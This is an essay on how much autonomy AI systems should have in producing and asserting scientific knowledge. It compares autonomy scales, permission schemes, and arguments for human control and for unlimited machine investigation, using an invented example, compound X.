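# How much autonomy AI systems should have in producing and asserting knowledge

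## What it means for a machine to produce and assert knowledge

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been used in science since the 1960s, when the Stanford program DENDRAL began to infer the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. For most of the time since, a person chose the problem and interpreted the output. Newer systems take over more of these steps. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a laboratory robot that King worked on. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, selected experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised its estimates. The AI Scientist, a program from 2024, starts with an idea for a machine-learning study, writes the code, analyzes the results and produces a finished manuscript.

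AI systems also produce text outside research. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 9% of US news articles were written partly or entirely by AI, and notes that language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, now produce whole encyclopedias. Scientists and philosophers disagree about how much autonomy such systems should have and on what terms people should accept their claims. Some of the disagreement comes from conflating ideas that are better kept separate.

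### From question to assertion

Before a doctor or another laboratory can rely on a new claim, such as the hypothetical "compound X slows disease Y", the claim passes through six stages. Either a person or a machine may decide at each stage.

Because budgets are limited, someone, usually a researcher or a funder, has to choose which disease to study and whether to look for a drug or a cause. A machine might make that choice, or it might choose only smaller questions within the project, such as which tissue to study. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) sorts chemistry systems into four levels and reserves the top level for systems that control the research agenda. A system one level down can complete a physical experiment and respond to the result without having any say in the experiment's purpose.

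A hypothesis narrows the question to a claim that an experiment could refute, such as that compound X blocks a certain protein and that blocking this protein slows the disease. A machine can rank ten thousand compounds and leave the choice to a chemist, or it can choose one itself. Adam represented its competing explanations in logical notation, with a probability for each, and no biologist had to choose between them.

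The next stage is the experiment, which includes the design (which cells, what doses, what to compare with) and the physical work. Machines often have less freedom at this stage than they appear to. As King points out, Adam could choose only among growth experiments on yeast, and Eve, a later robot for screening drugs, only among compounds and test conditions. People had already decided what could count as an experiment. A machine that tests compound X within such limits can choose the doses, but it cannot decide that cell cultures are the wrong way to study the compound.

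Analysis turns the measurements into a conclusion. Someone decides which runs to discard as faulty, which statistical test to apply, and whether a negative result is evidence against the hypothesis or only a sign that the experiment was badly run. Someone also decides how much to conclude, since the same numbers can be the basis for "compound X slowed the growth of diseased cells in a dish" or "compound X slows disease Y." These four stages, from the question to the conclusion, make up the production of knowledge.

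Validation is the set of checks that determine whether others accept the conclusion. For compound X these would be review by specialists and, above all, replication. For a theorem they might include a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Machines can do much of this work too. King reports a project that used Eve to test statements from the cancer literature, with two experimental teams and breast-cancer cells. It found significant evidence that 43 statements were repeatable and that 22 were reproducible or robust, meaning they held up when conditions changed. But running a replication does not settle whether it is good enough. A robot that repeats its own procedure may repeat its own mistake, so someone has to decide what counts as an independent check. King does not think review by another language model is sufficient.

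The last stage is assertion, which means presenting the claim as true so that others may rely on it and ask what supports it. The claim about compound X might appear in a journal article, a drug database, a press release or a chatbot's reply to a patient. Whoever controls this stage decides whether to publish the claim, in whose name, and with how much hedging.

### Production without assertion, and the reverse

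A system can have a great deal of freedom to produce knowledge and little to assert it, or the reverse. Suppose a machine runs a laboratory all night with nobody there. It picks compounds, tests them, drops the failures and arrives at compound X by morning. But it cannot assert this result itself, because its report stays in an internal folder until a named scientist has read and signed it.

A health chatbot, by contrast, may run no experiments but tell thousands of patients that compound X slows disease Y, with no person reading its answers first. If the claim is false, the chatbot may well do more harm than the unattended laboratory.

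Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research use a definition that covers both cases. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and also shapes the knowledge environment around it. They foresee such agents working as scientists, but also as journalists, educators and archivists, who largely select, arrange and pass on knowledge. An agent's effect on other people is enough for their purposes, so they leave open whether it can hold a justified belief, which some philosophers deny. A related dispute is whether a machine can assert anything in the full sense.

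In at least one case, the line between producing and asserting knowledge blurs. King would like research to end not in a manuscript but in an update to a shared, versioned database, where a validated result changes the probability attached to each hypothesis. Suppose the laboratory's machine writes to that database directly, and machines in other laboratories read from it when they plan experiments. Then there is no publication step for anyone to approve. The claim about compound X becomes an assertion as soon as the entry changes, and a rule that covers only journals would not apply to it.

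Keeping the activities separate is especially important because machines are better at some than others. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a two-year roadmap for the field, says that autonomous science is limited less by the ability of the models than by the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, similarly describes current systems as strong at searching, drafting and coding but much weaker at validating results and rejecting bad ones.

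### Autonomy, ability and permission

A system's autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person choosing, approving or correcting its steps. It does not measure how good the system is. A simple program that tests every compound on a shelf in alphabetical order may run for months without help, which makes it more autonomous than a much better program that stops after each result so a chemist can choose the next step.

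*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. It defines five levels by the user's role, from operating the system at the lowest to only observing it at the highest, and a developer can place the same model at different levels. However, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how often it involves a person.

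Permission is also separate from capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need a manager's approval. The scheme, developed by ExxonMobil staff for company use, gives a system two ratings. The first, from C1 to C5, records what the system can do and sets a ceiling on its autonomy. The second, from A1 to A5, records what the organisation allows it to do, given the risk, the chance of undoing a mistake and the accountability the organisation will accept. At A2 an agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and a person either approves its actions or can reverse or contain them. At A4 people set the goals and limits in advance and no longer watch each step, and at A5 they set only policies.

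Reversibility depends heavily on the setting. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled repository as reversible, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. A more capable system also doesn't have to be given more freedom. A weak system may be allowed to act freely within a narrow task while a strong one works under close supervision. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

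A single permission for a whole system may still be too coarse. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) ties permission to each action and its context. Low-risk code might run automatically, within limits on computing and network access, while scarce materials, sensitive data, physical instruments and communication with outsiders could each need explicit authorisation. Under this approach, the machine that studies compound X could simulate the molecule freely, but would need authorisation to use the last of a tissue sample and separate authorisation to send its results to anyone.

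### A scale from 0 to 5

Several scales of scientific autonomy exist. The six-level scale in King's August 2026 survey is a convenient reference point because it specifies the human's role as well as the machine's. The last column applies the scale to the invented claim.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Compound X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Carries out calculations, searches or transformations on explicit request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | Computes the average effect of a dose when a chemist asks for it |
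| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task | Define the task, provide the inputs, interpret the result | Ranks a list of compounds that a chemist supplies |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Joins several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly to select, approve or pass on information | Suggests compound X and a test for it; a chemist agrees and arranges the test |
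| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a fixed question and experimental space | Specify the objective, the available actions and the limits | Screens compounds against disease Y round after round, choosing each round from the last |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, runs experiments, integrates results and communicates conclusions within a broad domain | Specify high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | Starts from "find treatments for disease Y", decides to study one protein, arrives at compound X and reports it |
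| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, carries out extended programmes | Do not intervene in the discovery process | Settles on disease Y in the first place and invents the test |

The important change comes at level 3, where the system tests an idea, revises it and tests again without a person in between. People still choose the question and the set of experiments the system can run.

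King wants researchers to assign the level from a record of what people did, not from marketing. For compound X, the record would show who selected the disease, supplied the key hypothesis, repaired the failures, interpreted the data and formulated the claim. Replacing an empty reagent bottle hardly matters, but an expert who quietly corrects the machine's reasoning has done part of the science. King reports ability, reliability, significance and risk separately, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce rubbish.

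The same level number can mean different degrees of autonomy on different scales. A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials and chooses its next attempts based on its earlier results. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which sets out a scale for large research facilities, gives A-Lab as an example of level 5, full autonomy. On King's definitions it looks more like level 3, because people chose its domain and goal. A reader therefore learns little from a press report of a "level 5 AI scientist" without knowing which scale it uses.

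A closed loop also doesn't guarantee that the machine has learned anything about the world. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found nine closed-loop systems in the literature it covered. Judging by their released code, seven only reran or refitted something in response to an internal score. Another rested on its authors' claim, with no outside check. Only one revised a scientific hypothesis against an external measurement, and it dates from 2020, before large language models were used in such work. With compound X, a machine might spend a night improving its prediction score for the molecule without testing whether diseased cells respond to it.

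### What the scale leaves out

The largest omission is who may publish the result. Level 4 includes communicating conclusions, and people set "review points" there, but the level does not specify what happens at those points. Two systems could both be level 4 even if one sends its report on compound X straight to a public archive and the other has to wait for three signatures.

Elsewhere in his survey, King proposes that AI systems should not be listed as authors, since authorship carries a responsibility that software cannot bear. Human guarantors would take responsibility for each paper, and the machine would have a citable identity in the record of contributions. He also asks institutions to draw up a responsibility map before they deploy a system, naming who may authorise each class of experiment, who verifies the conclusions, who can suspend the system and who is accountable. The list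 is sensible, but it too has no separate entry for the decision to publish.

*AutoResearch AI* comes closer with a rival scale from L0 to L4, which tracks who validates results and who bears scientific responsibility, as well as who controls the workflow and carries out the tasks. At L0 researchers do everything, including deciding when a claim is mature enough to enter the scientific record. At L2 the machine may do most of the work, but people verify and accept the results. A system reaches L3 only when it can make credible progress without routine human checking of each step. At L4 it can complete the whole process by itself, subject to institutional oversight and later audit. By this standard The AI Scientist is still at L2, even though it produces finished manuscripts, because people have to judge whether its findings are valid and new. The survey, from May 2026, identified no mature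 example of L3. However, this scale still assumes that all forms of autonomy increase together, so it can't place the health chatbot, which makes claims freely but does no research.

A single number also hides differences between tasks within a project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an AI model for mathematics and search, rates, task by task, the autonomy of the AI tools that helped to build the model. It puts experimentation and deployment at the fourth of its levels, where the AI plans and acts within human objectives, and the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm at the second. The team rated its own project, by consensus, but a drug project could easily look similar, with the AI having a lot of autonomy in screening and very little in choosing the hypothesis.

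A higher level of autonomy need not be the goal. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* treats full autonomy as an unacceptable operational risk at national facilities, where many research groups share costly equipment and a failure is expensive. It aims for levels 3 and 4 there, but regards level 5 as the ideal for a laboratory run by its owner.

### Three positions

A scale can describe a machine's autonomy without settling how much it should have, and there are three broad answers to that question. The first is human control, under which machines may search, calculate and suggest, but a person chooses the question, judges the evidence and answers for the claim. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, applies this to published results, for which responsibility "remains exclusively with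 the human authors". The second is to let machines investigate without limits, choosing their own problems and putting forward what they find. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, set out its central aim, a fully autonomous science, but they also want safe deployment and do not ask for every limit to be removed. The third is graded autonomy, which allows different degrees of freedom for different tasks, on stated conditions such as how well someone can check the result. King leans this way, making the right level depend on demonstrated performance, uncertainty, reversibility and the consequences of error. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* leans the same way, describing a division of work in which machines would explore possible explanations while people guide the goals and judge the significance.

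The decisions about compound X might divide as follows under the three positions. The entries are illustrative, and people who hold the same position would disagree about some of them.

| Decision | People in control | No limits | Graded autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study disease Y | Person | Machine | Person; the machine may choose smaller questions |
| Propose that compound X slows it | Person, with suggestions from the machine | Machine | Machine |
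| Run the experiment | Person approves each one | Machine | Machine for tests on cells; a person approves tests on animals or patients |
| Draw the conclusion | Person | Machine | Machine, with a full record of the analysis |
| Accept the conclusion | Human reviewers | Machine | Person, after an independent replication that a machine may run |
| Publish the claim | Named human authors | Machine | Machine for results marked as provisional; a named person for claims that doctors may act on |

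Much of the dispute depends on whether people can still check what machines find. If checking is easy and reliable, graded autonomy permits nearly everything that advocates of unlimited autonomy want, and keeping a person at every step mostly slows the work. If people cannot check, graded autonomy moves closer to human control, and anyone who still wants unlimited autonomy has to argue for accepting results on trust. The positions also differ on whether more autonomy produces more knowledge or just more papers, what happens to encyclopedias and fact-checks when machines write them, and how much damage an unsupervised research system could do. Another question is who is responsible for the claim about compound X if it turns out to be wrong and no person ever worked it out.

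## The case for keeping people in control

Those who want people to stay in control of research want a person to make the main decisions, even where a machine could make them faster. Few of them want to keep AI out of research. Some base their case on the purpose of research, and others on the difficulty of steering a process that nobody understands. Others worry about what happens to a profession that stops practising its skills.

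### Understanding as the aim

A mathematician who proves a theorem usually learns why it is true, and the method of proof may work on other problems. If the aim of research is this kind of understanding, a correct result that nobody understands only partly achieves it.

Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist and a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, holds a strong version of this view. "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics", he said in a statement quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. He concluded that the subject can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians. He develops his own ideas without AI and mostly avoids reading AI-generated text.

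Scholze was speaking in support of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group of 16 researchers published on 2 June 2026. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University the previous September, and it does not ask for a ban on AI. The group starts from five values:

- Proof gives mathematicians the highest degree of certainty, and it also tells them why a conclusion holds.
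- Results have specific authors, who take the credit and answer for mistakes.
- Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment.
- Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
- Mathematics produces understanding and judgment in the people who do it, as well as theorems, and those people choose their own direction.

The group sees a threat to each of these. AI can write arguments that look like proofs but are wrong. Formal verification doesn't entirely remove this problem, because a program may check something other than what the author meant to prove. Poorly formulated definitions can cause this (Sorger, 2026, *IMU News 137*). Models also draw on published work without citing it properly.

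The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* summarises the remaining threats, which concern institutions. Universities may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would hurt researchers who lack access to it or object to the companies that control it. Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often with no paper that others could evaluate. Mathematicians may also move towards whatever questions AI handles well.

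The International Mathematical Union (IMU) endorsed the Declaration on the day it appeared, although Sorger, the IMU's secretary general, does not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. According to the Leiden Declaration's *News* (2026), it was also endorsed by the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University and by the journal *Nature*, in an editorial. The institute's endorsement is telling because an organization devoted to reasoning with computers has no obvious reason to distrust them.

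Wide support for the five values doesn't imply wide support for Scholze's view, because only the first and last are about understanding. A company could satisfy much of the rest by publishing its machine's proofs openly, citing earlier work fully and finding a mathematician to take responsibility for the proofs, even if nobody understood them very well.

The mathematician David Bachman presses this point with an example in *The Leiden Declaration*, a newsletter post about the declaration of the same name. Suppose the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true but its shortest proof is 10 billion lines long. A machine might find the proof and verify it formally, but a person reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than 300 years to finish it. Should mathematicians reject the proof? Bachman complains that the Declaration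 barely covers such cases, and he thinks its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values.

Someone who agrees with Scholze can answer that mathematicians would then know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why, and would still have work to do. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep looking for a better proof, but not to throw the long one away.

People can still gain understanding when a machine searches on its own. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a group of mathematicians who had Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, search overnight for certain complicated structures among the ways of reordering a set of items. When the mathematicians studied the resulting code, it shrank to about five lines in some cases, and from those lines they recognised higher-dimensional cubes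 that nobody had noticed before.

Outside mathematics, a blunter objection is that a cure has most of its value before anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. The objection is weaker for findings valued mostly for the understanding they provide, such as a slightly better estimate of the age of the universe.

The usual reply is that understanding is useful as well as satisfying. In *Computers can help us to do science, but they can't understand it*, the astrophysicist Stevance argues that a scientist who sees something work should ask why, and then try to make it fail. She leaves the comparison of sky survey images to computers, because comparing a single night's images by eye would take her a year. But she prefers the simplest tool that works, because colleagues who cannot understand a method cannot easily reproduce it or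 learn where it fails. She also warns about depending on a company's AI agent, since the company may raise its price, change the model or close.

For a drug, this reply supports more testing and some caution about new groups of patients. It does not support withholding compound X until someone can explain how it works, because a good trial can reveal many failures that a biologist might have predicted from the mechanism.

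### Epistemic control

Scientists also need some understanding of a process to steer it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in works from 2011 to 2021 that computational science weakens their control over such processes. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, sets out Humphreys's argument and then disputes how far it holds.

Humphreys begins with older instruments, which took over some of the work of human senses, while people still decided how to represent what the instruments detected. With a neural network, people design the hardware and the general architecture, but the computer builds the internal representation during training. In a traditional scientific model, most variables stand for something a specialist can name, such as the concentration of a protein. In a neural network, one feature of the data may be spread across many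 nodes, and each node may contribute to many features.

People and machines can work together as long as scientists can translate the machine's procedures and outputs into the terms of their own field. Humphreys thinks this translation often fails because of what he calls essential epistemic opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything about the process that matters for judging its result. The obstacle for people is the limit of human cognition, so working harder would not remove it. The machine then represents the phenomenon in a way that scientists cannot fully assess from their own point of view.

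Humphreys made this claim about what happens to control without concluding that scientists should refuse automation. He titled one of his papers "Why automated science should be cautiously welcome".

To test the claim, Ratti defines epistemic control by two conditions, adapted from a theory about autonomous weapons:

- **Tracking:** a method or instrument responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and they can establish that it does.
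- **Tracing:** at least one scientist can explain, in the field's own terms, how it reached its outcome.

The polymerase chain reaction, a standard technique for copying DNA, meets both conditions. Biologists can compare each step with current benchmarks and explain how the steps lead to the final product. Control increases as the conditions are more fully met. A neural network that labels a scan "cancer" because of non-medical information left in the image fails the tracking condition, even if it looks accurate on the available data.

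Ratti first disagrees with Humphreys by arguing that opacity matters only for some goals. Cancer biologists often want a mechanism, an account of which molecules act on which others and in what order. A large machine-learning model contains too many features for them to extract a mechanism from it, so for this purpose they lose control. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, and the tracking condition holds even though the model's inner workings remain obscure.

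He also points out that a machine-learning system is more than its internal representation. People define the problem, choose the data and decide what counts as good performance, and none of these choices is automatic. One common score for a classifier, the F-beta measure, combines precision P (the share of flagged scans that really show a tumour) with recall R (the share of tumours that the model finds):

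F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

The F-score combines precision and recall, and its β setting determines how much weight recall gets. Suppose that 100 patients have tumours. Model A flags 60 scans, 54 of them correctly, and model B flags 150, 95 of them correctly. With β at 0.5, which favours precision, A scores about 0.79 and B about 0.68. With β at 2, which favours recall, A scores about 0.59 and B about 0.86. People have to set β because the choice of model depends on whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, and they have to make that judgement.

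Yet Ratti concludes that scientists can have only partial control over science that uses machine learning, because they have to accept the goals it serves well. A biologist who set out to explain cancer may end up classifying it, because that is what the tool does, and may come to value prediction over explanation without deciding to.

I find his answer to Humphreys persuasive for the machine learning he has in mind, in which people build the system and interpret its output.

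The argument is less persuasive for more autonomous systems, because much of the control he describes lies in choosing problems, data and measures of success, and people lose some of that control whenever the machine makes one of those choices instead. He himself notes that developers are already automating feature engineering, in which specialists used to decide by hand which properties of the data a model should use.

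### Results that no single scientist can check

If control requires a person who can follow an entire result, much of science lost it long before neural networks. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then divided up the analysis, measuring 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it.

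Hardwig thinks a person can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. A physicist who insisted on checking everything personally would never reach the frontier of the field, and would end up with cruder beliefs than one who trusted colleagues. An advocate of autonomous science can ask why the physicist should not trust a machine with an excellent record in the same way.

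Hardwig's own account offers a possible reply, since he holds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. No one understood the whole physics experiment, but each part presumably had someone who understood it. Ratti's tracing condition likewise requires one or more scientists to follow the steps, but not every scientist to follow every step. But if an opaque model selects compound X, the chain may include a step that no one understands.

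Hardwig also notes that peers can expose a biased or dishonest colleague by testing that person's arguments, while a layperson can only accept or distrust an expert. Scientists who rely on an opaque machine are closer to the layperson's position, even in their own subject.

Hardwig's example shows that it is unreasonable to require any one person to be able to check a whole result, but it doesn't rule out requiring that somebody be able to check each part. An AI system can meet this second requirement by leaving laboratory readings, code and a record of its reasoning for specialists to inspect. If it leaves only a prediction, people have to rely on its past accuracy. That may be a good reason to believe the prediction, but it does little to help them see why the next one might be wrong.

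### Who sets the direction

Even a machine that explained itself perfectly would need a reason to study one thing rather than another. *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, from the newsletter cichicago, argues that science has no value apart from human judgment, because people's needs and priorities determine which problems are important and which results count as breakthroughs.

This is a good argument against handing the whole research agenda to a machine, but it applies much less to the later stages of research. If a funder chooses disease Y and leaves a closed-loop laboratory to find a treatment, the funder has still set the direction, even though the laboratory picks the compounds.

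People can keep the formal right to set the research agenda and still lose much of their control over it. Sorger worries that some areas of mathematics will become fashionable because AI works well in them, whatever mathematicians think of their importance, and he calls this a real loss of autonomy for the discipline. Ratti describes a similar shift in biology, from explanation towards prediction. In both cases researchers still choose the agenda, but they are under pressure to choose work that their tools make easy.

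Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor at Northwestern University's medical school, goes further and argues in a Newsday essay that science does not need autonomous AI at all. He objects even to the promise to keep "humans in the loop", because it makes people accessories to a machine's process. He would instead put AI in the loop, to verify and strengthen work that people produce. Otherwise, he fears, people may lose control over what counts as science, which would benefit AI developers and whoever owns the infrastructure.

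Hosseini disputes the main arguments for autonomy, which are that it would improve health, cut costs and help with climate change. He argues that science improves health only when it is aligned with human values, which people dispute and cannot easily translate into algorithms. He says estimates of the savings often leave out maintenance, environmental damage, human oversight and the work of correcting errors. He also doubts that autonomy would help with climate change, because people already know enough to act but lack the policies to do so.

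He is right to ask for a better accounting of costs, though he doesn't provide one. The climate argument works only where lack of knowledge isn't the obstacle, and for a disease with no treatment, it is. His point about values shows that people must set the goals and judge the outcome, but they could do both with a closed-loop laboratory that pursues a goal they chose. To rule out that laboratory too, he would have to argue that people can't adequately evaluate what it produces.

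### Keeping the skill

The argument about skill is that doing research helps people choose its direction well. The Leiden Declaration states, as part of its fifth value, that expert knowledge is essential both for using mathematics and for posing new questions. People gain much of that knowledge by doing research themselves. If machines do the research instead, people may no longer be able to choose good questions, even if they still have the authority to choose.

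Information Matters' *In Defense of Human-Led Science* (2026) distinguishes doing science from producing it. Papers are products, and a machine can produce them faster, but a faster supply does not train reviewers to recognise a promising idea in a flawed paper or to redirect a struggling student without discouraging them. Experienced reviewers can do these things because they have spent years making mistakes and thinking about them.

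Quanta Magazine describes how Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to work on a 42-year-old open problem about an optimisation method. The model kept giving him incorrect proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and fed them back. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result. Someone without his training could not have told the useful steps from the errors.

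Mathematicians like Ryu may become harder to train. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, told the magazine that AI can instantly solve many of the problems he sets, which can discourage students from building up their "mental muscles". Joel David Hamkins of the University of Notre Dame used to assign a lot of homework but has stopped because students hand in so much AI-written work. Another mathematician, whom the magazine does not name, sees a serious risk that AI will speed up established researchers while preventing new ones from being trained.

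These reports come from experienced teachers and deserve weight, but they do not measure lost research ability. They also concern students' use of chatbots more than autonomous laboratories. A university could protect training by moving work into the classroom, as Hamkins has done, or by requiring doctoral students to do some projects unaided, while still letting machines work freely elsewhere. Some skills may also be safe to lose, since few scientists regret no longer doing long calculations by hand. The skill argument is strongest for the abilities people need to judge machines, because if those disappear, there may be nobody left who can notice the loss.

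Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote an essay called "Please don't automate science". *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, a notice from the university, reports his concern about what role human researchers will have once AI systems generate hypotheses and read the literature.

In *Where we're at*, Togelius (2026) also describes asking an AI coding agent to write an entire paper on AI in games. He chose only the field and the style, which was that of his own work with a colleague. He told the agent to think of the idea, write the code, run the experiments and not stop until it had a paper it was proud of. A doctoral student who worked this way would finish a paper but get very little practice in research.

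Part of this concern is about the people who do research, and it would remain even if machines did the work better. Many scientists value the activity itself and would lose something if it disappeared. That loss is real, but it falls mainly on scientists, and patients waiting for a treatment could reasonably ask why their interests should come second.

### The price of waiting

Keeping people in control usually takes longer, as its defenders admit. The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to consider that preserving their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Bachman reads this as placing human-centred norms above the growth of knowledge. Few people usually suffer when a theorem in pure mathematics arrives a year late, but a delay in medicine can do great harm.

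Whether to wait for human review depends partly on how likely the machine is to be right. Suppose doctors could start using compound X today, or wait three months while specialists check the machine's analysis and catch every error. If the drug works, it saves 200 lives a month. If it doesn't, 100 more patients die each month because they gave up an older treatment, and nobody notices for a year. If p is the probability that the machine is right, waiting leads to an average of 600p avoidable deaths, and going ahead leads to 1,200(1 − p). Waiting is better when p is below two-thirds. At 50%, waiting leads to 300 avoidable deaths and going ahead leads to 600. At 90%, waiting leads to 540 and going ahead leads to 120.

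The numbers are invented, and a real drug would need clinical trials whoever discovered it. But in general, the more reliable the machine is, the harder it is to justify a human check that delays everything it finds. Somebody still has to estimate p, however, and the machine's own confidence is poor evidence for it. When a new kind of system has no record, or a familiar one is used in a new field, people may not know whether p is 50% or 90%, and the case for a human check is then much stronger.

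## The case for letting machines investigate without limits

The argument for unlimited autonomy is that when delay causes deaths and a machine is usually right, the machine should not have to wait for people at any stage of research, from choosing a problem to publishing the results. Hardly anyone defends this position in full. Even researchers who want fully autonomous science would keep some limits, although several of their arguments, if sound, would justify removing more of them.

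### Who comes closest

Ross King and his colleagues built Adam, their yeast robot, to run a closed loop, which already takes people out of part of the research process. Biologists knew that yeast had certain enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, but had not found the genes for them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam looked for these genes. The robot took an enzyme with no known gene, found genes for the same enzyme in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis. To test one, Adam grew a strain of yeast that lacked the gene alongside a normal strain, with and without added nutrients, and compared how well they grew. It could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days.

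Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 enzymes. The team checked three of the 12 with manual experiments and found support for six more in the literature.

King's hopes at the time were fairly modest. He wanted "teams of human and robot scientists working together in laboratories", according to the press release *Robot scientist becomes first machine to discover new scientific knowledge* (2009).

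Kitano (2021) sets a more ambitious goal in *Nobel Turing Challenge*: to build AI systems that can do research autonomously and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. He describes Adam as "highly automated, but not autonomous", because people had designed both the problem and the process in detail. The systems he proposes would choose their own topics and explain the value of their results. He expects some institutions to use "free-run modes", in which a system explores hypotheses that its owners might never think of.

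But Kitano also wants people to monitor such systems to prevent misuse, and he thinks strict ethical guidelines may be necessary as autonomy increases. The people who run a system remain responsible for the outcome. "The robots aren't going to take over", he says in *When robots become researchers*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where he also predicts international rules.

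Krenn and Champion imagine artificial scientists that explore the universe without human input. They want to turn curiosity, surprise and interest into goals that a machine can calculate and pursue. Some programs that play video games already use a simple version of curiosity. They earn a reward for taking actions whose consequences they cannot yet predict, and this reward alone, without the game's score, can teach them to play many games. A machine with a better version of curiosity might find its own research problems. But Krenn and Champion leave the broad direction of research and the allocation of resources to people, and want people to be able to verify what the machines find.

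### People are the slowest step

The argument from speed is the easiest to state:

1. It is better to make discoveries sooner.
2. When machines can form and test hypotheses quickly, human decisions take up much of the remaining time.
3. Therefore, machines should make those decisions instead.

Kitano (2016), in *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond*, complains that human cognitive limits have left scientific discovery a "cottage industry". People could also quickly become a bottleneck in approving experiments. If a biologist spent five minutes on each of the 1,000 experiments that the robot scientist Adam can start in a day, approving them all would take 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour working days.

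People could instead approve experiments in batches, and the time saved by removing them would then depend on how long the other steps take. Suppose a biologist takes a day to approve a batch and the yeast takes four days to grow. Removing the biologist shortens the cycle from five days to four, which is useful but would not transform biology. If a machine needs only an hour to test a mathematical idea and then waits a day for a mathematician, removing the mathematician shortens the cycle from 25 hours to one. Kitano expects the speed and accuracy of experiments to determine whether his challenge succeeds.

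The argument therefore works best for small, frequent decisions. It gives little reason to take away a decision that people make once a year, such as which disease to study. It is also unclear whether faster cycles produce proportionally more knowledge, and this would need to be measured.

The first premise also has exceptions. Krenn and Champion mention the accidental discovery of an easily reproduced bioweapon, or of an algorithm that breaks modern encryption. Making those discoveries sooner is not better, and a person who delays them is doing something useful.

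### Hypotheses that people would not try

Another argument would apply even if people worked as fast as machines:

1. People mostly test hypotheses that seem plausible and important to them.
2. Some true and important hypotheses seem neither until someone has made other, less impressive discoveries.
3. A machine that does not share people's expectations would test some of these.
4. Therefore, requiring human approval for each hypothesis will cost us some important discoveries.

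Kitano calls the difficulty in the second premise the horizon problem. A scientist who always takes the most promising next step may never reach a major discovery if the path to it begins with dull results. Kitano proposes that machines generate and test as many hypotheses as possible without first judging their importance. For example, each little-studied protein has only a small chance of being a useful drug target, but there are many of them. If there were 5,000, each with a 1% chance, a sensible biologist might decline to study any particular one, but a machine that studied them all could be expected to find about 50 targets.

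He finds encouragement in the board game Go. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games and beat the best human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves, used no human games and played better still.

Krenn and Champion describe how Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from collisions between very dense stars. Hundreds of researchers had worked on such detectors for decades, yet the AI produced more than a dozen new designs that were, at least in theory, more sensitive. The physicists could confirm this by calculation, but after half a year of study they still did not understand why the designs worked. A rule that a physicist must find an idea sensible before anyone pursues it might well have excluded these designs.

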